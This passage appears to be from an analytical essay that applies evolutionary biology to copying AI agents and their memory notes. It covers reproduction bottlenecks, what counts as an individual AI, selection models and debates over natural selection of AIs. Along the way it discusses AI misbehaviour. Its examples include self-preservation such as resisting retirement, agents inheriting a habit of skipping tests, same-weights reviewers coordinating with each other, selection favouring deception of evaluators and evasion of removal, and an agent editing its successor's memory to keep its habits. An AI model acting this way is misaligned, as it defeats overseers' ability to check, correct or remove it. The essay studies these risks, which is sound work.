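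### Reproduction without a shared bottleneck

Full-state copies would seem less marginal as examples of reproduction if passing through a narrow stage, such as a single egg, were only one way to reproduce. In *Reproduction Expanded*, O'Malley (2016) objects that standard concepts of reproduction come from animals. She points to single-celled organisms that spread their reproductive strategies over several generations, and to partnerships between species that combine different modes of reproduction. Neither fits the model of one parent reproducing through one egg.

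A lichen, for example, is a partnership between a fungus and algae or photosynthetic bacteria. Godfrey-Smith describes how it can reproduce by shedding fragments that contain both partners. Its fungus can also release spores, and a spore forms a new lichen if it meets suitable algae. In the second case the fungus narrows to a spore, but the algae come from elsewhere, so the whole lichen never passes through one narrow stage.

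An agent combines lines of descent in a similar way. The company's agent gets its weights from a developer, its harness from an open-source project and its notes from a predecessor. If the company installs a new model and keeps the notes, the weights start a new generation but the notes don't. This difference is lost in a single bottleneck score, so it makes more sense to score the weights and notes separately.

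O'Malley's objection weakens the case for defining reproduction as requiring a bottleneck, but it doesn't change the effects a bottleneck has. A lineage that never passes through one may still reproduce, but it also keeps its corrupted notes.

Godfrey-Smith later adopted a framework that covers more kinds of life cycle. *Complex Life Cycles and the Evolutionary Process* (2016) treats reproduction as production combined with recurrence, and compares life cycles by where multiplication, bottlenecks and sex occur in them. Ferns are a standard example of why this helps. A fern releases spores, which grow into small plants, usually flat and heart-shaped. These plants produce sex cells, which fuse and grow into ferns. A fern's immediate offspring looks nothing like it, but the fern form recurs in the next generation.

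A partial handoff also has two stages. An agent produces a text, and the text then helps to produce an agent. How much the copies differ depends on the stage at which the multiplication happens. Suppose the company wants ten copies of one agent, each starting with ten of its sixty notes. If the software draws ten notes once and starts all ten copies from them, the copies begin identical. If it draws separately for each copy, the copies inherit different sets of notes, although the bottleneck is still ten notes wide.

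### Rival answers to what the individual is

Family trees record descent among running agents, but people might also want to know which thing has goals, or which thing to hold responsible. Biology has no single answer to what counts as an individual. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Biological Individuals* notes that the category of biological individuals may include evolutionary, developmental, genetic and metabolic individuals.

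*The Artificial Self* (2026), from the group that ran the persona experiment, discusses five candidates for what an AI's "self" might be. The choice changes what would count as self-preservation and what a copy is. The middle columns of this table show the effect on copies of the company's agent.

| The individual is | A fresh restart is | A full-state copy is | The group's example of self-preservation |
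|---|---|---|---|
| The running instance | A new individual | A new individual with an inherited past | Keeping the user engaged so that the conversation lasts longer |
| The weights | The same individual running again | The same individual running twice | Preventing the model's retirement |
| The persona | The same individual, if the prompt brings out the same character | The same individual, unless its character changes | Getting the persona into training data |
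| The lineage | A new branch from the file | A continuation of the parent's branch | None given |
| The whole system of model, memory and tools | A new system with the same design | A duplicate system | Gaining more tools or using a smarter model |

*The Pando Problem* argues that no answer is right for every purpose. It compares AI systems to grafted apple trees, which have one variety's roots and another's branches. Moving the company's notes to a different model would be such a graft. The essay also distinguishes the machinery that predicts text from the character that appears in a conversation, so one set of weights can support several characters.

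The essay warns that assuming AI systems are individuals in the way humans are leads to two kinds of mistake. People may expect an AI system's goals to be more stable than they are, even though its behaviour depends heavily on context. They may also overlook cooperation between runs they count as separate agents. The essay illustrates the second mistake with a person holding a toothpick in each hand and trying to make the hands fight. A real contest is difficult because the same brain controls both hands and knows what each is about to do.

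This matters if the company has one agent review another's merges. The company gets a second opinion if each instance counts as an individual, but if individuals are counted by weights, the same individual is checking its own work. The essay suggests that similar systems might coordinate without exchanging messages, because each can treat a prediction about the other as evidence about itself, though it supports this with arguments from decision theory rather than measurements. Shared notes are a more obvious risk. A reviewer made by copying the full state also has the note that recommends skipping the test suite, so it may well approve a merge without tests. A reviewer started fresh from the weights lacks the note but still shares any blind spots in the weights.

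Asking the model which candidate it prefers will probably not settle the matter. *Incoherent AI identities can also be stable* extends the group's experiments by giving models self-contradictory identities in their system prompts. Models could keep preferring these identities even when offered coherent ones, though the pattern was weaker in GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. A stable preference may therefore reflect the prompt rather than any fact about where the individual begins and ends.

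*How to Count AIs*, an article on legal liability, argues that the law has to establish which AI caused a harm before it can hold anyone accountable. It notes that even today a "single" agent is often a group of instances based on several models. Suppose a copy of the company's agent skips the tests and merges faulty code that harms a customer. The copy made the merge, its parent wrote the note that led to it, and both run on weights that came from somebody else. Switching off the copy would leave the note in place wherever else the company had copied it.

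In *Individuality and Selection Redux*, Prieto challenges the widespread assumption that something must be an individual before selection can act on it. If Prieto is right, biologists could study selection among memory files or whole fleets without first deciding which of them is the agent.

### When a group becomes one unit

Several agents can also become parts of a larger individual, as cells did in the first animals. Biologists call this a transition in individuality. *Autogenic transitions in individuality* (Rainey, 2026) sets out when humans and AI systems would go through one together. The composite would need its own parents and offspring, and a population of composites would have to meet Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection. The conditions are general enough to apply to a team of agents, though Rainey doesn't discuss that case.

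Suppose the company has several teams of ten agents, and each team shares a memory folder. The agents in a team exchange notes, divide up tickets and depend on one another's scripts. The team is therefore integrated, but integration alone doesn't give it offspring. If the company fills each new team with the best agents from all the old ones, the new team has many partial parents but no single parent team. If it instead starts each new team from one existing team's complete folder, the new team has one parent team. A division of labour that arose in the parent team can then pass to the new one, even though no single agent contains it.

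Rainey distinguishes two kinds of transition. In a fraternal transition, relatives form the new unit, as cells do in a body, and they need a life cycle that lets the group reproduce. A team of agents from one weights file is closest to this kind. In an egalitarian transition, unrelated partners form the new unit, as two microbes did when they merged to produce the complex cell. The partners need aligned reproductive interests and some form of joint heredity. These requirements would be a problem for a team of models from different developers, because one developer might update or withdraw its model while the others stayed the same.

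The rule that new teams come only from existing teams could be the company's own policy. Rainey calls such outside conditions scaffolds and accepts that they can promote reproduction of the whole. But reproduction that depends on a policy can end when the policy changes. If the company began copying successful agents between teams again, an agent could leave descendants without its team, much as a contagious tumour spreads without reproducing its host.

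Rainey's own example is a whole business. Businesses vary and compete, but they don't ordinarily reproduce. If a business stored its routines, knowledge and decision structures in a portable AI system, someone could copy that system into a new setting, where it would recruit new people and produce a company resembling the first. Rainey describes the analysis of human-AI relations as speculative and reports no case of this happening.

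Much of today's AI fails to meet these conditions for the simpler reason that it doesn't reproduce independently. Rainey describes large models that developers retrain and update as showing "persistence without descent". They keep acquired improvements from one version to the next, so they can change a great deal over time. The company's agent would be in a similar position if it kept one growing memory folder and nobody copied it.

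In past transitions, the parts lost much of their independence. The mitochondrion, which supplies energy in complex cells, descends from a free-living bacterium that lost most of its genes and came under the control of the cell's nucleus. An agent in a fully integrated team might likewise keep no notes of its own and have no successors except through the team. Counting it as a separate individual would then do little to help the company predict what the next team will inherit.

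## How selection acts on each way of copying

The company can make more copies of some agents than of others, whatever it counts as an individual. How this affects later agents depends on retention, the share *r* of a parent's acquired deviation that its copy starts with.

Animal breeders predict the effect of such choices with a rule. If the chosen parents exceed the herd average by *S*, their offspring exceed it by *h*²*S* on average, where *h*² is the heritable share of the variation. The gain stays in the herd, and the next round adds to it. Acquired habits differ because a handoff that loses information pulls each copy back towards launch behaviour. This shrinks the copy's whole deviation from that behaviour, including the gains from earlier rounds.

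Let *m* be the agents' average deviation from launch behaviour at the end of a run, and *m* + *S* the average of those the company chooses as parents. If the copies acquire no further deviation on average, their mean is

*m*′ = *r*(*m* + *S*).

The Price equation, which Harris derives in his paper on self-designing AIs, leads to the same formula. It splits the change in a trait's average into the covariance between the trait and the relative number of offspring, which here is *S*, and the average change from parent to offspring, which here is (*r* − 1)(*m* + *S*). Adding both to *m* gives *r*(*m* + *S*).

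The mean stops changing when it reaches *rS*/(1 − *r*). Like the drift model, this is an illustration and not a measurement of agents.

| Retention (*r*) | Mean after 5 rounds | Mean after 20 rounds | Long-run mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.97*S* | *S* | *S* |
| 0.9 | 3.7*S* | 7.9*S* | 9*S* |
| 1 | 5*S* | 20*S* | No limit |

Suppose agents close an average of 40 tickets a week at launch, and each month the company copies agents that beat the fleet's average by two. With fresh restarts, the average stays at 40. It settles at 42 with *r* = 0.5 and at 58 with *r* = 0.9. Reaching half of the larger gain takes about seven months, while reaching half of the smaller one takes one month. The gains fade if the company starts choosing parents at random. At *r* = 0.9, only 35% of the gain remains after ten months of random choice.

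The model keeps *S* fixed, but selection reduces the differences between agents, so *S* shrinks unless new experience creates more. *S* also has to measure lasting differences in how agents work, because an agent that closed more tickets only because it had an easy month has no advantage to pass on to its copies.

### Skills and shortcuts accumulate together

Selecting agents by ticket count favours useful know-how as well as shortcut-taking. Suppose each round adds 1 unit of know-how and 0.5 units of shortcut-taking. The table shows where the two traits settle under four kinds of handoff.

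| Handoff | *r* for know-how | *r* for shortcuts | Long-run know-how | Long-run shortcuts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly complete record | 0.9 | 0.9 | 9 | 4.5 |
| Short summary that loses both equally | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Edited record that drops the shortcuts | 0.9 | 0.1 | 9 | 0.06 |
| Summary that keeps rules but loses reasons | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1 | 4.5 |

Shortening the handoff reduces both know-how and shortcuts but leaves their ratio at two to one. The ratio improves only if the handoff keeps a larger share of the know-how than of the shortcuts. It can also get worse, for example if a summary keeps the advice to skip the test suite but omits which test hangs.

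If the work itself adds an average of *b* to a habit in each run, the long-run mean becomes (*rS* + *b*)/(1 − *r*). With *r* = 0.9 and *b* = 1, the mean is 10 without selection and 14.5 if selection favours the habit with *S* = 0.5. If selection opposes the habit equally strongly, the mean is still 5.5.

### What selection has to work with

Among fresh restarts, selection can act only on differences between versions of the weights file and seed prompt. These versions pass on exactly, so this is evolution without mutation. For this case, Harris derives a form of Fisher's fundamental theorem in which average fitness (here, the average number of copies an agent leaves) rises each round by the variance in fitness divided by average fitness. It stops rising when only the fittest of the original types remain.

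Suppose the company starts with equal numbers of agents running each of its twelve combinations of file and prompt. Agents with the best combination leave an average of 1.2 copies each per month, and the rest leave an average of one. The best combination makes up half the fleet after about 13 months and 99% after about 38.

Full-state copies can keep changing without new files or prompts, because every agent learns something different during its run. But the company copies the whole state at once, so if the agent with the best script for sorting tickets also has a note that insults a customer, every copy gets both. Biologists call a similar effect in genes hitchhiking, in which a harmful gene becomes common because it lies next to a useful one. A partial handoff can separate the script from the note if someone or something notices that only the script is worth keeping.

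The main trade-offs are as follows.

| | Fresh restart | Partial handoff | Full-state copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed at which learned improvements build up | None build up | Depends on *r* | Fastest |
| Speed of a deliberate change to the prompt | Takes effect at the next launch | The same, unless the handoff contradicts it | Old records may delay or block it |
| Learning lost at each copy | All of it | Whatever the handoff omits | None |
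| Fidelity | Exact to the launch version | Varies from copy to copy | Close to the parent, faults included |

Low fidelity also affects which agents do well over several rounds. Suppose agent A earns two copies a month, but half of its handoffs lose a detail the copy needs to work. Agent B earns 1.5 copies a month, and 90% of them work because its notes are simpler. A leaves one working copy a month and B leaves 1.35, so B's lineage takes over even though A performs better. Harris describes the same effect in organisms, where biologists call it "survival of the flattest", and notes that experiments on evolving viruses have confirmed it. A company that uses lossy handoffs may therefore end up selecting for agents that are easy to summarise.

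### Whether the bottleneck itself would evolve

So far the company has set *r* by choosing how to copy. In organisms, the width of the bottleneck can itself evolve. *The Evolution of Biological Individuality by Social Niche Construction* (Ryan, 2016) proposes how this could happen without anyone planning a better-organised body and without natural selection for one.

A narrow bottleneck makes the cells of a group close relatives, so they benefit more from cooperating. More cooperation can in turn favour traits that narrow the bottleneck. As a side effect, this feedback shifts selection from cells to whole bodies. Ryan finds such bottlenecks at several levels of life, including the founding of insect colonies and the inheritance of mitochondrial DNA.

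Ryan's simulations follow groups of particles that multiply, interact and start new groups. The particles interact under rules from game theory, such as the prisoner's dilemma, in which a particle does better by defecting whatever its partner does. Ryan first fixed the bottleneck size and measured how common cooperation became under three games, then let the size evolve under two of them.

Several assumptions behind this account fail for the company's agents. In an evolving lineage, offspring inherit the width of the bottleneck from their parents, and a new width spreads only if its carriers leave more descendants. The company's way of copying is a setting in its own software, and in Rainey's terms it is a scaffold. An engineer can change the setting for every agent overnight, and can base the change on a forecast instead of past results.

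Ryan's mechanism also needs parts with conflicting interests, which a single agent may lack. A founding cell carries a whole genome, but an operator can choose how much of each kind of material to pass on, such as keeping all scripts and deleting all advice.

Selection among operators could change how much of an agent gets copied. If companies that copied full states outperformed those that restarted agents from weights, and others imitated them, full-state copying would spread even though no agent chose it.

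If agents choose how to copy themselves, whether their successors inherit the rule they follow depends on where it is stored. Suppose one agent writes "give your successor every note" in its memory folder, and another writes "start your successor from the prompt alone". The first rule passes to the next agent along with the notes. The second is lost at the first restart because the restart leaves the folder behind. An acquired preference for passing on more notes can therefore be inherited, but an acquired preference for fresh restarts can't be unless someone adds it to the prompt or the launch software.

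Selection for other traits may also favour high retention. *Early usage and meaning of evolvability* quotes a 1986 essay by Braterman, who imagined a population whose members copy their own structure with accuracies from 0 to 1. Suppose the company keeps the best tenth of its agents each round, and that half of these pass on everything they learned while the other half pass on nothing. When their copies face the same test, all the copies of the first half pass, but only a tenth of the second half's copies do. Accurate copiers then make up 91% of the survivors, and 99% after another round.

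This calculation assumes that the test stays the same, that copies inherit their parents' accuracy, and that the measured performance comes from what they learned. If the company replaced its slow test server, agents that had faithfully inherited the habit of skipping tests could lose their advantage. *Evolutionary Connectionism* treats as an open question whether evolution systematically changes its own workings in ways that help later adaptation. It did not do so in Hintze's populations that stopped mutating.

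### The locked-copy theorem

Harris asks what happens when AI systems design their successors and people decide how much computing power each line of successors gets. That allocation is the system's fitness. The designs form an endlessly branching tree, and a lineage never returns to an earlier design.

Fitness does not always rise in this model. If every program designs one slightly worse successor, fitness declines forever. Harris's theorem rules this out if fitness has a finite upper bound and every program has at least a fixed probability η of producing a "locked" copy. A locked copy has the same fitness as its parent and produces only further copies like itself. The average fitness then approaches the highest reachable value, *f*\*, and almost all running programs end up with fitness close to *f*\*.

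The proof fixes a level *a* slightly below *f*\* but above (1 − η)*f*\*, then compares the group of all locked programs with fitness above *a* to the group containing everything else.

1. The first group includes at least one line that multiplies by more than *a* each generation, and none of its members ever leaves it.
2. In the second group, programs with fitness of at most *a* multiply by no more than *a*.
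3. The second group's other members are unlocked programs with fitness above *a*. They send at least a share η of their offspring to the first group, so they add at most (1 − η)*f*\* offspring each to their own, which is less than *a*.
4. The first group therefore grows faster and its share approaches 100%. This works for every *a* in the range, however close to *f*\*.

For example, with η = 0.1 and *f*\* = 2, *a* can be any value between 1.8 and 2. The theorem doesn't give the rate at which one group outgrows the other. If the two groups multiplied by 1.95 and 1.90 each generation, the ratio of the first group's size to the second's would take about 27 generations to double.

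Without locking, average fitness can fluctuate forever, even if each program has a chance η of producing an offspring at least as fit as itself. In the long run, its geometric mean over time is only guaranteed to stay at or above η*f*\*. If fitness has no upper bound, a large share of the population can repeatedly have very low fitness even with locking, because a new program can outgrow all earlier locked copies and still produce many failures.

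The theorem fits some ways of copying better than others:

| Way of copying | Are the copies locked? | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh restarts from a fixed file and prompt | Yes, if all later copies also restart from them | The fittest existing combination takes over |
| Full-state copies in a chain | No, because each agent learns before the next copy | The theorem gives no guarantee |
| Repeated starts from one saved full state | Yes | The saved skills and faults both persist |
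| Partial handoffs | No, because successors inherit only part | The model does not cover this case |
| Agents with shared memories | No, because each has several parents | The model does not cover this case |

The company could approximate the theorem's conditions by reserving a tenth of each design's launches for unchanged restarts and using the rest to try new prompts. It would also have to treat a state saved from a running agent as a new design and stop it from accumulating changes between copies. Harris lists partial inheritance as an open problem. The model also assumes that each program's fitness is fixed, so a new test server or a different mix of tickets would violate that assumption even for fresh restarts.

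The fittest agents are not necessarily the most useful. Harris considers a case where fitness is the sum of real capability and deception of human evaluators, and the two evolve independently. Under the theorem's conditions, both rise to their highest reachable values. Harris suggests that objective, automated tests would remove the reward for deceiving people, though agents could still exploit flaws in the tests. For example, the company's ticket count is automated but still rewards skipping the test suite.

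### Whether this counts as natural selection

Researchers disagree about how much such selection resembles evolution in nature. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that competition between companies and between militaries will favour AI agents that spread at people's expense. He counts it as inheritance if later agents resemble earlier ones, whether through copying, modification or imitation. By that standard, even a model trained from scratch inherits something if its developers reuse an earlier model's data or design.

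The philosophers Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, accept that AI systems can meet Lewontin's conditions but deny that this is enough to predict selfish agents. Using Godfrey-Smith's scheme, they argue that evolution becomes less Darwinian when intelligent agents direct it. Designers make large, planned changes instead of small random ones, borrow from many lineages at once and choose what to copy. Dogs also meet Lewontin's conditions, yet breeders made many of them meek. Boudry and Friederich add that "domesticated" does not mean safe, since breeders can also select for aggression.

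Boudry and Friederich's description fits the twelve combinations of file and prompt well, because people write every variant. It fits full-state copying less well. The company deliberately chooses which agents to copy by their ticket counts, but it may never read the notes that pass to the copies, so selection for everything else in the folder is unplanned.

The biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels raise a similar concern. The abstract of their 2026 paper, reproduced in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*, contrasts "breeder" scenarios, such as the breeding of prompts, with "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in an open environment. In a later reply to Boudry, they argue that people will have to judge increasingly complex systems by their outward behaviour. Boudry answers in *What Does AI Want?* that breeders did the same for millennia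 without knowing any genetics. That precedent is not entirely reassuring, because Boudry and Friederich also mention crops that turned poisonous when breeding reactivated a dormant gene. Early breeders could not read genes, whereas an operator can read an agent's notes, but habits trained into the weights are much harder to inspect.

The two sides also disagree about who selects. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry quotes the trio's objection that anyone can copy and modify open models and agent templates, so many users shape what spreads, which "looks less like husbandry and more like ecology". He replies that thousands of independent breeders also shaped dogs and medieval crops, and that their varied aims make it less likely that one kind of AI will win everywhere. His reply works better for users who exchange edited prompts than for those who exchange whole memory folders, because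 the folders can also carry habits that no user chose.

Boudry and Friederich also argue that selection weakens when lineages share improvements freely. Sharing does make agents more alike, which leaves fewer differences for selection between agents to act on. But a note can spread through a shared folder even if no agent that reads it is copied. Boudry and Friederich accept that analysing ideas as replicators can be useful when people copy them without much thought, and the same seems to apply to agents that copy notes without reviewing them.

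All of them agree that AI systems evolving without human control would be dangerous. Müller and colleagues add that imperfect attempts to remove such systems would favour those best able to evade removal, as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria. Boudry accepts this but expects a continuing arms race, as with computer viruses, rather than a lasting defeat. This argument holds only if survivors pass on what helped them survive. If every copy started from the same file and prompt, an evasive trick learned during a run would disappear with the agent that learned it.

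Uncontrolled copying and evolution can therefore occur separately. In Palisade's test chain, agents copied themselves but passed on nothing they had learned. Boudry and Friederich class most computer viruses as marginal cases because these also multiply without a source of variation. The company's full-state copies are the opposite case, since they inherit differences but multiply only when the company decides. The Darwin Gödel Machine is another example. Müller and colleagues see it as a step towards an ecosystem, while Boudry points out that people still set the benchmarks that determine which agents reproduce.

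Selection might still be directed rather than blind if AI systems made those decisions. Boudry and Friederich expect that capable systems would plan their own evolution. Hendrycks worries that people would then have less influence over the goals of the next generation of AI systems. An agent that edited its successor's memory to preserve its own habits would be directing inheritance, but not for the company's purposes.

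*Reply to Boudry* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2026) appeals to the precautionary principle, under which a lack of certainty is no reason to delay cost-effective protection. In *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) find the distinction between breeders and ecosystems useful but argue that regulators need measurable thresholds to apply it. They want assessments to cover both the model and the agentic system around it. For copied agents, such an assessment could record who can start a copy and use the between-parent share to estimate how strongly copies inherit acquired differences.
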